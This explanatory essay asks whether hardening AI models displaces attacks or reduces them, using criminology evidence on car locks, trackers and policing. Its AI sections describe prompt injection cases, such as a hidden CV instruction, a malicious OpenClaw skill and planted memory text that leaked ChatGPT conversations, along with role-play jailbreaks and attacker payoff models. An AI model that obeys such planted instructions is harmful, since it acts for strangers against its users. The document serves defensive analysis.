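# Does hardening AI models displace attacks or reduce them overall?

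## What displacement means, and how an attack on an AI agent can move

Crime displacement happens when a protective measure blocks an offender's first choice and the offender moves to another place, time, target or method. Criminologists have studied it since the 1970s, usually alongside target hardening, which means making a particular target harder to attack, as a lock does for a car. In reviews of the evidence, they have found that displacement follows only some measures and seldom cancels the whole reduction in crime. Similarly, when developers train AI models to resist manipulation, people who want the money or data an AI system can access may look for another way in or give up.

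The usual measure of this training is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios within a set number of attempts, in which an attack works. Developers' own figures had been falling slightly by November 2025, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), though attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. A falling rate on a model does not necessarily mean fewer people are harmed, because harm also depends on how many attacks take place and what attackers do once the first route stops being worthwhile.

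### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that acts through tools. It can open web pages in a browser, run commands in a shell (a program that accepts typed commands) or send emails. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes agents as hybrids of AI models and conventional software.

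An agent's scaffolding is the software around the model. It includes tools, a memory that holds notes and records from earlier sessions, plug-ins that add abilities and that outsiders often write, and connections to MCP servers. These servers are programs that offer tools or data to agents over a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Many organisations also run a gateway, a program that passes their requests to AI models and often stores the access keys for those models. An agent's credentials are these keys and the passwords that let it into a mailbox or a code repository.

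Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the morning's emails. The scaffolding sends the model the request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with the name of the tool that reads the inbox. The scaffolding then uses the stored password to fetch the messages and passes their text to the model, so text written by strangers is now in the same input as the user's request. The model then either writes the summary or calls another tool.

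Prompt injection exploits that mixing. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The trick can work because a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, and engineers found a way to stop the database from ever running a visitor's entry as a command. David C thinks it very possible that no equivalent fix exists for language models.

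A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, if a developer trains a chatbot never to swear, a user might jailbreak it by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. Role-play of this kind is among the first things attackers try, according to the British government guidance *AI Insights*. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as Willison (2024) complained in the blog post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. For displacement, the useful difference is who attacks whom. A jailbreaker is a user who wants something from the model, whereas in the CV case the user is the victim and the attacker is a stranger who never touches the system.

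### Attacks through the model and attacks around it

An attack through the model works only if the model reads something and acts on it, while an attack around the model doesn't depend on what the model does. For example, if a flaw in a gateway's login check lets a stranger in, the stranger can take the stored keys without using the model. Better model-level robustness, meaning the model's resistance to inputs that would make it misbehave, can therefore block only attacks through the model.

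Security advisories for OpenClaw give one indication of how much of an agent lies outside the model's protection. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in January 2026 and connects a model to messaging services, files and a shell. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted the 470 advisories filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway, the central broker between OpenClaw's other parts, and 119 concerned the connections to messaging services. Only 11 concerned the context window, the text that the model reads during a session.

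Attackers may never have used any of these flaws. The flaws found also reflect where researchers happened to look. The component that screens commands before they run had the most advisories in February but ranked third by April. Not all of the other 459 are routes around the model, either. An attacker may be able to reach a flaw in the code that runs commands only after getting the model to request a particular command. Suwansathit and colleagues trace one such chain from a model's tool call to control of the user's computer.

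Where an attack enters the system therefore doesn't reliably show which class it belongs to. OpenClaw users can install "skills", plug-ins that consist largely of written instructions for the model. One malicious skill posed as a tool for stock prices. Its text claimed that the user first had to install another program, and the agent passed this on as if it were routine advice. A user who followed it installed the attacker's software. The attack entered through the plug-in registry, which is scaffolding, but it depended on the model repeating the planted text, so a model that recognised the trick could have stopped it.

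The same holds for text planted in an agent's memory or in the description of a tool. A tool with malicious program code is different, because the code runs whether or not the model is fooled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that one compromised tool can carry both dangers. A workable test is whether the attack would still succeed if the model ignored every planted instruction.

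Protection in the scaffolding can close routes around the model and also limit what a hijacked model can do. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a prompt injection that does little damage in an agent with narrow permissions could expose private data in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes that engineers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the security rules outside it, much as an operating system does with the programs it runs.

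The paper examines eleven real attacks. In one, an instruction planted in a web page or document altered the saved memories of ChatGPT's Mac application, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. A model that ignored the instruction would have prevented this. So would a rule barring outside content from writing to memory, or one barring the application from contacting arbitrary servers. The paper concedes that somebody has to write such rules, and that this is difficult. An agent's job changes with each request in ordinary language, so its permissions can't be declared in advance like those of a phone app that does a fixed job.

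Research on agents tends to measure one class of attack at a time. *IterInject* (2026), a study of automated prompt injection, uses attack success rate as its main metric and leaves infrastructure compromises out of scope. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) excludes attacks on an agent's web management page, on the grounds that web security research already covers them. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that if an attacker gives up on planted text and targets the login page instead, the success rate will reflect the improved defence against planted text without counting the new attack.

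### Six kinds of displacement

Thomas Reppetto distinguished five forms of displacement in 1976: offenders may change the place, time, target, method or type of crime. Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth in 1990, in which new offenders take up opportunities that others have left. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, calls this sixth form replacement, because the original offender has not moved. It still belongs in the list because the victims are no better off. In the table below, the first four examples of ordinary crime come from Hesseling's review of 55 studies, *Displacement* (1994), and the last two follow the police guide.

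| What changes | Ordinary crime | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Place | After cameras went into four London Underground stations, some thefts and robberies moved to nearby stations without them | An attacker sends the same planted text to a company that has not added the protection |
| Time | During a campaign to make drivers lock their cars in Plymouth, some car crime moved to the early hours | An attacker waits for a new model version, or strikes before a repair reaches users |
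| Target | When a public housing estate got window and door security, some burglars turned to the privately owned homes there | An attacker looks for agents that run on a less robust model |
| Method | When London post offices put up screens, some robbers switched to threatening staff with guns at the screen | An attacker drops planted text and uses a flaw in a gateway's login check |
| Type of crime | Robbers turn to petty theft | An attacker stops hijacking agents for their data and steals access keys to resell |
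| Offender | New offenders replace those whom the police arrest | Another group takes over after a provider closes the first group's accounts |

A single shift can fit several rows. Hesseling notes that a burglar may change neighbourhood, tactics and hour at once. Similarly, an attacker who stops planting text and instead exploits a gateway flaw at a different company has changed method, target and place. This makes displacement hard to rule out. Pease argued that if blocked burglars scattered into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, even total displacement would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in the crime figures.

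Some forms of displacement are probably more likely than others. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, offenders who change at all mostly choose something close to what they did before, because those changes are the easiest to make. Physical distance matters little online, so for attacks on agents "close" probably means using the same skills. If so, a blocked prompt injector would probably first try the same planted text on a weaker model. Breaking into gateways takes different knowledge, though many computer criminals already have it.

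Barr and Pease called displacement benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the crime it replaces, and malign when it does more. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a simple example in which a scheme prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more occur in another, which is still a net reduction of 50.

Counting attacks is not always enough, though, because their severity can also change. Robberies at the London post offices fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, while failed attempts increased, many of them with guns. Most people would accept that exchange. But if attackers of AI agents moved from hijacking individual users' assistants to breaking into gateways that hold the keys of whole organisations, there could be fewer attacks and more damage.

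Hardening can also have the opposite side effect. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), Clarke and Weisburd called a fall in offending beyond the places, people, crimes or times that a measure covers "diffusion of benefits". One of the two processes they identified behind it is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far the risk of arrest extends. For example, the University of Surrey installed cameras over three of its four car parks, and thefts and vandalism fell from 138 incidents to 65 in a year. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that the fall was just as large in the car park without camera coverage, probably because offenders knew about the system but not about its limits.

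Discouragement occurs when offenders decide that the reward no longer justifies the effort, even if their chance of arrest hasn't changed. After Australian banks strengthened their defences in the late 1980s, robberies of shops, petrol stations and betting shops fell as well. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that many robbers had decided commercial robbery in general was no longer worthwhile. The AI equivalent would be attackers who fail repeatedly against hardened models and then give up attacking agents altogether, including weakly protected ones.

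### When an attacker moves and when an attacker stops

Whether to expect displacement or diffusion depends on what one assumes about offenders. If they must commit a certain amount of crime, blocking one opportunity only sends them to the next. In the 1980s, Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke proposed instead that offenders weigh reward against effort and risk. If so, according to Clarke and Weisburd, displacement depends on how far other crimes offer roughly the same benefits without disproportionately more effort or risk. When Germany began to fine motorcyclists who rode without helmets, motorcycle thefts fell, since a thief without a helmet now stood out. Car thefts rose only slightly, and bicycle thefts declined. Neither vehicle was much of a substitute for a thief who wanted the thrill of a motorcycle.

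A small model makes the logic easier to follow. Let *V* be the value of a successful attack to the attacker, *p* the probability that a given route succeeds and *c* the cost of trying it, in which one can include the risk of arrest. Each route then has an expected payoff of

*p* × *V* − *c*.

The attacker takes the route with the highest payoff, and stops if every payoff is negative. For simplicity, suppose the victim loses exactly what the attacker gains, so the expected loss per attack is *p* × *V*. All the figures here are invented. The value *V* is 100. The route through the model succeeds 30% of the time at a cost of 5, and the route through a flaw in the scaffolding succeeds 10% of the time at a cost of 8. Hardening then cuts the success rate of the model route to 2%.

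| Situation | Payoff, model route | Payoff, scaffolding route | Attacker's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 30 − 5 = 25 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Model | 30 |
| After hardening | 2 − 5 = −3 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Scaffolding | 10 |
| After hardening, scaffolding route costs 12 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Neither | 0 |

In the second row, the attack success rate on the model has fallen by 93%, but the expected loss has fallen by only two thirds, so reporting just the first figure would overstate the benefit. In the third row, the scaffolding route costs the attacker slightly more, and the attacker stops entirely instead of switching to it. Adding that cost before the model was robust would have achieved nothing, because the attacker was not using the scaffolding route. The combined benefit of the two kinds of hardening is therefore larger than the sum of their separate benefits.

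Hardening the model further can increase the expected loss in this example. At a success rate of 8%, the model route still has a payoff of 3, so the attacker stays with it and the expected loss is 8. Cutting the rate to 2% pushes the attacker to the scaffolding, and the expected loss rises to 10. Malign displacement can be much larger than that. If the scaffolding route succeeded half the time at a cost of 40, its payoff would be 10, so the attacker would prefer the unhardened model, with its payoff of 25. After hardening, the scaffolding route would be the best option, and the expected loss would rise from 30 to 50.

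The invented cost of 5 may be unrealistic. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of false reports aimed at AI trading agents, puts the cost of generating the text at under one cent and the cost of posting it at next to nothing. One false item can reach every agent that reads the same news feed, so an additional victim costs the attacker nothing. In the model above, suppose that a single planted text, still costing 5, reaches four agents. Even at a 2% success rate, its payoff is 8 − 5 = 3, which beats the 2 available from a scaffolding attack on one victim. The attacker therefore has no reason to switch to scaffolding attacks, even though the planted text fails against most targets. Attackers can also spread the cost of a scaffolding attack if one flaw opens many installations, so the low cost of reaching more victims does not determine which method they will choose, but it does make them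 less likely to stop attacking.

This model of attackers' choices also assumes that they use only one route at a time. That fits a burglar with one evening better than a group with automated tools, which might use every profitable route. Such a group would have been attacking both the AI model and the scaffolding from the start, for an expected loss of about 40. Hardening the AI model would cut this to 10. The scaffolding's share of the losses would rise from a quarter to all of them, even though no attacks had shifted to it.

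### Do attackers know the payoffs?

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows every probability, but real offenders often do not. An English bus company put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet; the schoolchildren responsible could not tell which buses had working cameras. Clarke and Weisburd report that annoying phone calls fell by about 20% in parts of New Jersey after the telephone company introduced a device that showed the caller's number, although only 1 or 2% of customers had one. Such mistakes can produce diffusion of benefits in the model, because the attacker acts on the success rate they believe in. Someone who thinks that the scaffolding route works 5% of the time, when the true rate is 10%, expects a payoff of −3 and gives up.

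*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that attackers often write prompt injections without knowing the developer's instructions to the model or how the system filters its input. They can learn by trial and error. *IterInject* assumes an attacker who watches what the agent visibly does and revises the planted text accordingly. But a run of failed tool calls may alert the defender, and David C recommends watching for such failures.

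Scaffolding is often easier to study in advance. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* assumes that attackers know how the system works, which is a cautious convention in security research, not a finding about real attackers. For OpenClaw, however, this assumption is nearly true, because anyone can read the code and the advisories describe hundreds of its flaws. An attacker who has just failed against a hardened model would not have to guess whether the scaffolding is also well defended. Unpatched installations still have the published flaws, and the attacker can test for them at leisure.

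Attackers also take time to learn that a model has been hardened. An attacker who still expects a 30% success rate when the actual rate has fallen to 2% will keep trying, at a loss, until repeated failures correct that estimate. During that period the hardening looks better than it will later, because the expected loss per attack is 2, and it rises to 10 once the attacker has learned to go elsewhere.

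## Car locks, immobilisers and hidden trackers

Displacement is unusually easy to measure in car theft. Most owners report a stolen car, because insurers require it and the police may find the car. The registration number also shows roughly how old the car was, and so whether it was built with a particular kind of lock. Researchers can therefore measure thefts of both protected cars and the unprotected cars near them.

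### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

In July 1961 West Germany began to require an anti-theft device on every new car, and on every new motorcycle that could reach 25 km/h. Owners of existing vehicles had until the end of June 1962 to add one. Manufacturers could choose the device, and they chose a steering column lock. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994), which compares three countries, reports that motor vehicle thefts in West Germany were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960.

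British researchers at first believed the effect on cars had been much larger. The Home Office study *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew and colleagues, 1976) put the fall in German car thefts at 62%. But Webb explains that the 1960 count, unlike the 1963 count, included motorcycles. Nobody knows how far thefts of cars alone fell in those first years, because the German police counted them separately only from 1963.

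The number of German thefts was back at its old level by 1970 and had doubled by 1980, but there were also far more vehicles to steal. Between 1969 and 1980 thefts rose by 92% and the number of vehicles by 91%, so the risk to an average vehicle hardly changed. The risk to cars kept falling, while thefts of mopeds and motorcycles grew to 70% of the total in 1980. The law exempted the slowest mopeds, and a thief could wheel a locked motorcycle away by lifting its front wheel.

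Webb reads this as displacement from cars to mopeds. Few thieves returned to cars when Germany's helmet fines later cut motorcycle theft. That fits a suggestion by the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Patricia Harris that locking every car within a year or so had broken teenagers' habit of stealing cars.

In Britain, manufacturers put steering locks on all new cars, but not existing ones, from January 1971 under a voluntary agreement with the government. Mayhew and colleagues tested the effect by sampling the last cars that each of London's 23 main police divisions recorded as stolen or taken in 1969 and in 1973. Cars up to three years old fell from 20.9% of the thefts in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, although their share of the cars on the road rose slightly. A new car's risk fell to about a third of its earlier level. New motorcycles and commercial vehicles, which the agreement did not cover, showed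 no such improvement.

Meanwhile the risk to older cars had nearly doubled, and total vehicle thefts in London were some 80% higher in 1974 than in 1970. The researchers concluded that the locks had probably redirected some thieves to older cars. Older cars' share of thefts rose from 79% to 95%. Even if every thief who met a lock took an older car instead, that shift would have raised thefts of older cars by only about a fifth, so most of the extra risk must have come from a general rise in car theft.

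Mayhew and colleagues concluded that the police gain little when only part of a class of property becomes secure, and they cited Germany as proof. The mistaken figure of 62% made the German evidence look stronger than it was. The corrected fall of 20% still contrasts with Britain, where national vehicle thefts rose 42% between 1969 and 1973, but the comparison is between different countries about a decade apart, so much besides car locks could explain the difference.

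The London figures are a better reason to think coverage matters. In 1973 about 37% of the city's cars had steering locks, and thieves took one in 32 of the 1.2 million or so without them. To steal the same number in 1980, when the researchers expected 81% of cars to have locks, thieves would have had to take one in 13 of those without. The researchers doubted that owners and insurers would tolerate that risk, and they expected casual theft to fall as old cars were scrapped.

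That prediction was only partly right. The rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales rose by only about a fifth between 1980 and 1990, while the rate of theft from inside vehicles doubled. Thieves who couldn't drive a car away may have stolen its contents instead, although Webb points out that car stereos had become more tempting and that victims had become more likely to report these thefts. Police also recovered a shrinking share of stolen vehicles, which suggests that the locks deterred people who wanted a ride home more than people who wanted a car to sell.

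### Engine immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by joining wires. European Union law required one in every new car from October 1998. Manufacturers began fitting them before the deadline, and in the Netherlands the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

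That change happened so quickly that the economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013) could treat it almost as an experiment in *The Engine Immobilizer*. They followed thefts of 24 car models, from the small Suzuki Alto to the BMW 5-series, in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. Manufacturers had made the immobiliser standard in different years for different models, so the economists could compare cars of the same model from before and after the change, while allowing for the car's age, year of manufacture and year of theft. Alarms and central locking spread more gradually, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden drop in theft between one year's cars and the next.

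The working paper reports that the theft rate was 72% lower for cars with the device, and 26% higher for older cars without it once protected versions of the same model were on sale. This leaves a net reduction of 46%, with roughly a third of the gain offset by more thefts of older cars. But the economists read these percentages directly from coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which overstates large falls. A coefficient of −0.72 means the theft rate is multiplied by *e*^−0.72, or 0.49, which is a fall of 51%. Converted the same way, the increase for older cars is 30% and the net reduction is 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40%.

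The estimated increase in theft of older cars, as thieves moved to them, has a standard error half its size, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 67%. Theft fell by about half among the two cheapest classes of car, but by only about 15% among executive cars, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Van Ours and Vollaard think joyriders, who mostly took cheap cars, gave up more easily than professionals.

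Evidence from other countries suggests that such gains can take a long time to show in national figures. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a later Home Office report, estimates that immobilisers took between eight and 14 years from the first models to reach half of all vehicles in each of seven countries. In the five years after that point, recorded thefts fell in every country, by between 34% and 46%. In the five years before it, the changes had ranged from a 33% fall to a 9% rise. Australian thefts kept rising until 2001, probably because thieves still had plenty of unprotected cars to steal.

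The halfway mark is arbitrary. Five of the seven countries reached it in the same year, 2000, so a wider decline in crime could explain part of the fall. The United States and Canada provide stronger evidence, because they reached it only in 2006 and their steep falls also came later.

In England and Wales, vehicle theft began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilisers, and thefts of unprotected cars also fell sharply. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilisers with between a quarter and a half of the total fall. Farrell and Brown (2016) argue in *On the Origins of the Crime Drop* that better security on some high-risk models from the mid-1980s had already begun to change the trend.

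The first condition for a large overall reduction in attacks is therefore that most models in use are protected. Old and weak AI models stay in use alongside new ones, so hardening only the newest model may protect its users but leave attackers many other targets. A company can retire a model it hosts for all customers at once, which no carmaker could do with an old car, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

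### Trackers that thieves could and could not identify

Lojack is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards, hidden in a car. When an owner reports a theft, the company switches the transmitter on remotely and searchers follow the signal. The device doesn't stop a thief from driving the car away, and no sticker shows that it is installed.

Lojack, a hidden car tracker, went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and later in other American markets. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt reasoned that visible precautions such as deadbolts may push crime onto neighbours, whereas hidden ones may protect the neighbours too. Car theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after Lojack arrived, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, an NBER summary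 of their work. Other causes may have contributed to those falls. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three devices in a central city prevented about one theft a year.

That is a surprisingly large effect, since only 1.5% to 2% of cars had the device. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) explains how it could happen. A thief who can't tell which cars have transmitters must treat all similar cars as equally risky, and a workshop that strips stolen cars takes that risk again with each car it accepts. If 2% of cars have transmitters, someone who steals one car has a 2% chance of picking one with a transmitter, but a workshop that takes in 50 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of receiving at least one. A single signal can lead the police to the whole operation, so to avoid the danger, thieves have to steal fewer cars of every kind.

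In Mexico, thieves could avoid cars with Lojack because Ford dealers advertised which models had it. Ford was Lojack's only customer there at first, and from 2001 it installed the device in certain new models in four states that contain Mexico City and Guadalajara. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars with its own past. Comparing states with and without Lojack would have been misleading, because thieves who moved to the states without it would have changed the theft figures there too.

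| Cars | Thefts a year before Lojack | Estimated change in thefts a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with Lojack, in the four states | 247 | −119 (−48%) | 2 |
| Other models, in the four states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%) | 236 |
| The same Ford models, in other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) | 5 |
| Other models, in other states | 824 | +42 (+5%) | 49 |

The extra 22 thefts in other states equal 18% of the 119 that Lojack prevented. Most of them probably happened near the protected area, since thefts of the same models rose by 156% in the nearest states, up to 320 km away. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to the trade in stolen parts. A workshop with orders for parts of a particular Ford model needs another car of that model, which it can get from a neighbouring state.

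The 18% figure covers only displacement to the same models. For other models in the four states, the standard error is about twice the whole reduction of 119 thefts, so the data can't rule out either substantial displacement to those cars or a substantial benefit to them like the American one. The 2008 draft concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented, so the answer changed considerably as the analysis developed.

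The Mexican programme supports the idea that uncertainty protects cars. Ford paid for the first year of the tracking service, and only 60% of owners then paid about $100 a year to keep it. Yet the reduction in theft risk was 44% in the second year, compared with 51% in the first. Owners who let the service lapse probably kept much of its protection, because thieves could not tell which cars were still tracked.

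Dutch immobilisers may also have protected some cars that didn't have them. Thieves can't see an immobiliser, but they could tell roughly how old a car was from its Dutch number plate, and could learn that the Peugeot 205 never had one as standard. Van Ours and Vollaard found that the last cars made without immobilisers had lower theft rates than slightly older ones, perhaps because thieves mistook them for protected cars. The researchers had too little data to be sure.

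Visibility is thus the second condition, because thieves who can identify the protected cars can avoid them and steal others. Attackers can often learn which AI model they face because companies advertise it. A well-known robust model is therefore more like the Fords in Mexico, which thieves could identify as protected, than the Boston cars with hidden transmitters. Concealing the model's identity would probably help less than hiding a tracker did, because attackers who fail seldom face anything like a car thief's risk of arrest.

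### How long the gains lasted

Steering locks were easier to defeat than immobilisers. By 1971, London police officers could already get past many of them when moving illegally parked cars. Morgan and colleagues conclude that steering locks held thieves off for a limited period, while immobilisers remained a strong deterrent for more than two decades.

For about the first ten years, thieves had almost no way to defeat an immobiliser directly. Some stole keys from showrooms, changing rooms or homes, and others could haul a car away on a truck. Then thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics so that the engine would start without the original key. They could also steal keyless cars, which unlock and start when the owner's fob is nearby, by using equipment to relay the signal from a fob inside the owner's house.

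Tools for defeating immobilisers were available when Morgan and colleagues reported in 2016, but vehicle crime in England and Wales was still only about a fifth of its mid-1990s level. One possible reason is that buying a tool takes money and planning, which would deter people who steal on impulse. Another is that casual thieves had not yet heard of the tools, in which case the reduction would last only until experienced thieves told them.

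Even while the gain lasted, some of the remaining thieves did more harm per theft, because they broke into houses for car keys or robbed drivers of them. Others chose vehicles that immobilisers protect poorly. Recorded vehicle thefts in England and Wales rose by 3% in the year to June 2015, the first increase in two decades, mainly because more scooters and motorcycles were stolen. Thieves can carry these off without starting the engine.

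## Policing and burglary schemes: how displacement is measured

Records of street crime and burglary don't show which targets were protected, so criminologists who study police patrols and burglary schemes compare places. They count crimes in the protected area, in the streets around it and in a similar area farther away, before and after the scheme starts. If crime falls in the protected area and rises in the surrounding streets but doesn't change in the distant area, some offenders have probably moved.

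Researchers long treated measuring displacement as an afterthought. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) describe an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, that they believe was the first to make displacement its main subject.

### Two police operations in Jersey City

The team chose one small area around Cornelison Avenue, where many women sold sex on the street, and another around Storms Avenue, which had a lot of drug dealing and violence. They dropped a third site, chosen for its burglaries, because the police did not carry out the plan there consistently.

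The researchers wanted sites where displacement would be visible if it happened. The surrounding streets needed enough crime for a fall to be noticeable, but not so much that a few extra offences would be hard to detect. They avoided sites next to a physical barrier that might stop offenders from moving. They also preferred crimes that people commit for money, assuming these offenders would feel pressure to keep offending somewhere.

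The researchers marked out two catchment areas around each target area, one immediately beside it and one a little farther away. Neither received extra policing. Officers carried maps of the target areas and had to justify any arrest they made outside them.

The police did much more than patrol the target areas. On Cornelison Avenue, two officers worked full time, undercover policewomen arrested prostitutes' clients in seven operations, and the police had a fence built around a troublesome patch of woodland. They also worked with community groups that offered social services and drug treatment. Storms Avenue, which had previously had two officers, gained a squad of nine. Prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders, and officials used building regulations to pressure landlords and businesses.

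Buyers and sellers of drugs or sex rarely report each other, so police records would have missed much of the activity. Twelve trained observers therefore watched single blocks for 20 minutes at a time and counted what they saw. They made more than 6,000 of these observations in nine rounds before, during and after the operations.

In the first month, observed prostitution on Cornelison Avenue fell by almost 70%, from about three incidents per observation to one. After adjustment for the citywide trend, it also fell by 63% in the nearer catchment area and 55% in the outer one. Drug activity around Storms Avenue fell by 55% in the first month. The adjusted falls in its catchment areas ranged from 33% to 80%, but these streets initially had so little drug activity that the changes could have been due to chance. Disorder, such as public drinking and loud arguments, fell significantly in the target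 area and both catchment areas.

The experiment had no control area, because Jersey City had no suitable match and more observation would have been expensive. Instead, the team used emergency calls from the whole city to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. That is a weaker comparison than counting the same behaviour in similar streets, and the experiment covered only two sites. Even so, neither site showed signs of crime moving to nearby streets.

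### Why the offenders stayed

The researchers interviewed 98 people arrested in the target areas, and an ethnographer spent time with people in and around the prostitution site. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six drug offenders (11.8%) said they had moved their activities elsewhere.

Most of the offenders lived near where they worked and relied on people they knew there. One woman said she kept to familiar areas so she could find help if she needed it. Drug sellers also feared the dealers who already controlled other areas. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one seller said, adding that people got killed that way.

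These interviews probably understate how many people moved. Someone who left Cornelison Avenue for good in the first week was unlikely to be among those arrested there later. The observers' counts are better evidence on this point, at least for moves of a few blocks.

Many offenders did change how they worked. Some women arranged meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting on the street, and several worked very late at night or early in the morning to avoid patrols. One tried selling drugs but used them herself and fell out with her supplier. Weisburd and colleagues think the switch to arranged meetings may have been an improvement for residents, since it moved prostitution off the street. But an observer counting people on the street would have recorded this change as a fall in prostitution.

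The fall in the catchment areas has at least two likely explanations. Police had taken some offenders off the streets for long periods who had probably also been committing crimes in the neighbouring blocks. Other offenders did not know where the operation ended or how long it would last, so they may have avoided streets where the police were doing nothing new.

Attackers of AI agents face fewer obstacles to moving to new targets. Someone who sends planted text to a different company doesn't need friends there or have to fear the people already attacking it.

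### The weighted displacement quotient

Many police forces and councils can't afford thousands of observations, but they do have crime counts. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, developed a measure that needs little else, using residential burglary as their example. Let *A* be the number of crimes in the protected area, *B* the number in the area beside it and *C* the number in a control area that the scheme does not affect. A subscript 0 marks the count before the scheme and a 1 the count afterwards. The weighted displacement quotient is

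(*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀).

Dividing by *C* removes the general trend, so if crime doubles everywhere, none of the ratios change. The denominator is the change in the protected area relative to the control, and it is negative if the scheme has worked. The numerator is the same calculation for the neighbouring area. If crime there has risen relative to the control, the numerator is positive and the quotient is negative, which indicates displacement. If crime there has also fallen relative to the control, both parts are negative and the quotient is positive, which indicates diffusion.

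Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area and rise from 80 to 90 in the neighbouring area, while the control area stays at 200. The protected area's ratio to the control area falls from 0.50 to 0.30, a change of −0.20. The neighbouring area's ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.45, a change of +0.05. The quotient is 0.05 ÷ −0.20, or −0.25.

A companion measure, the total net effect, gives the result as a number of crimes. The formula in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* is

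(*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀ − *A*₁) + (*B*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀ − *B*₁).

Each bracket is the number of crimes that would have occurred if the area had followed the control, minus the number that did occur. In the example, the scheme prevented 100 − 60 = 40 burglaries in the protected area. The figure for the neighbouring area is 80 − 90 = −10, meaning 10 extra burglaries. The total net effect is 40 − 10 = 30 burglaries prevented.

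The quotient equals the second bracket divided by the first, here −10 ÷ 40 = −0.25, which means that a quarter of the prevented burglaries reappeared next door. At −1, every prevented crime has reappeared. Below −1, the increase next door is larger than the reduction in the protected area, so the two areas together have more crime than they would have had without the scheme. The Center's guide *Be alert to unexpected benefits* describes this last case as possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

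The quotient's sign is meaningful only if crime in the protected area has fallen relative to the control. If crime has risen relative to the control in both the protected area and the buffer zone around it, both parts of the quotient are positive, so the result is too. That looks like diffusion, although neither area has benefited. Bowers and Johnson therefore attribute displacement to a scheme only where crime in the protected area has fallen, since a scheme that blocked no crime gave offenders no reason to move.

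The result depends heavily on the control area. The next table keeps the example's counts for the first two areas and changes only the counts for the control area.

| Crimes in the control area | Prevented in the protected area | Change next door, relative to the control | Quotient | Total net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, then 200 | 40 | 10 extra | −0.25 | 30 prevented |
| 200, then 160 | 20 | 26 extra | −1.30 | 6 extra |
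| 200, then 240 | 60 | 6 fewer | +0.10 | 66 prevented |

If crime was falling by a fifth anyway, the same scheme caused more burglaries than it prevented. If crime was rising by a fifth, the scheme reduced burglary next door, because burglaries there rose from 80 to 90 when they would otherwise have reached 96. An evaluator who picks an unsuitable control area can therefore get both the direction and the size of the effect wrong.

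A control area that is too close to the scheme can distort the results. If the scheme's benefits spread into the control area, crime falls there too, and the scheme appears to have achieved little. If displaced offenders go there instead, crime rises and the scheme looks more effective than it was. Bowers and Johnson suggest either placing the control outside a buffer zone around the protected area or averaging results from similar areas far away.

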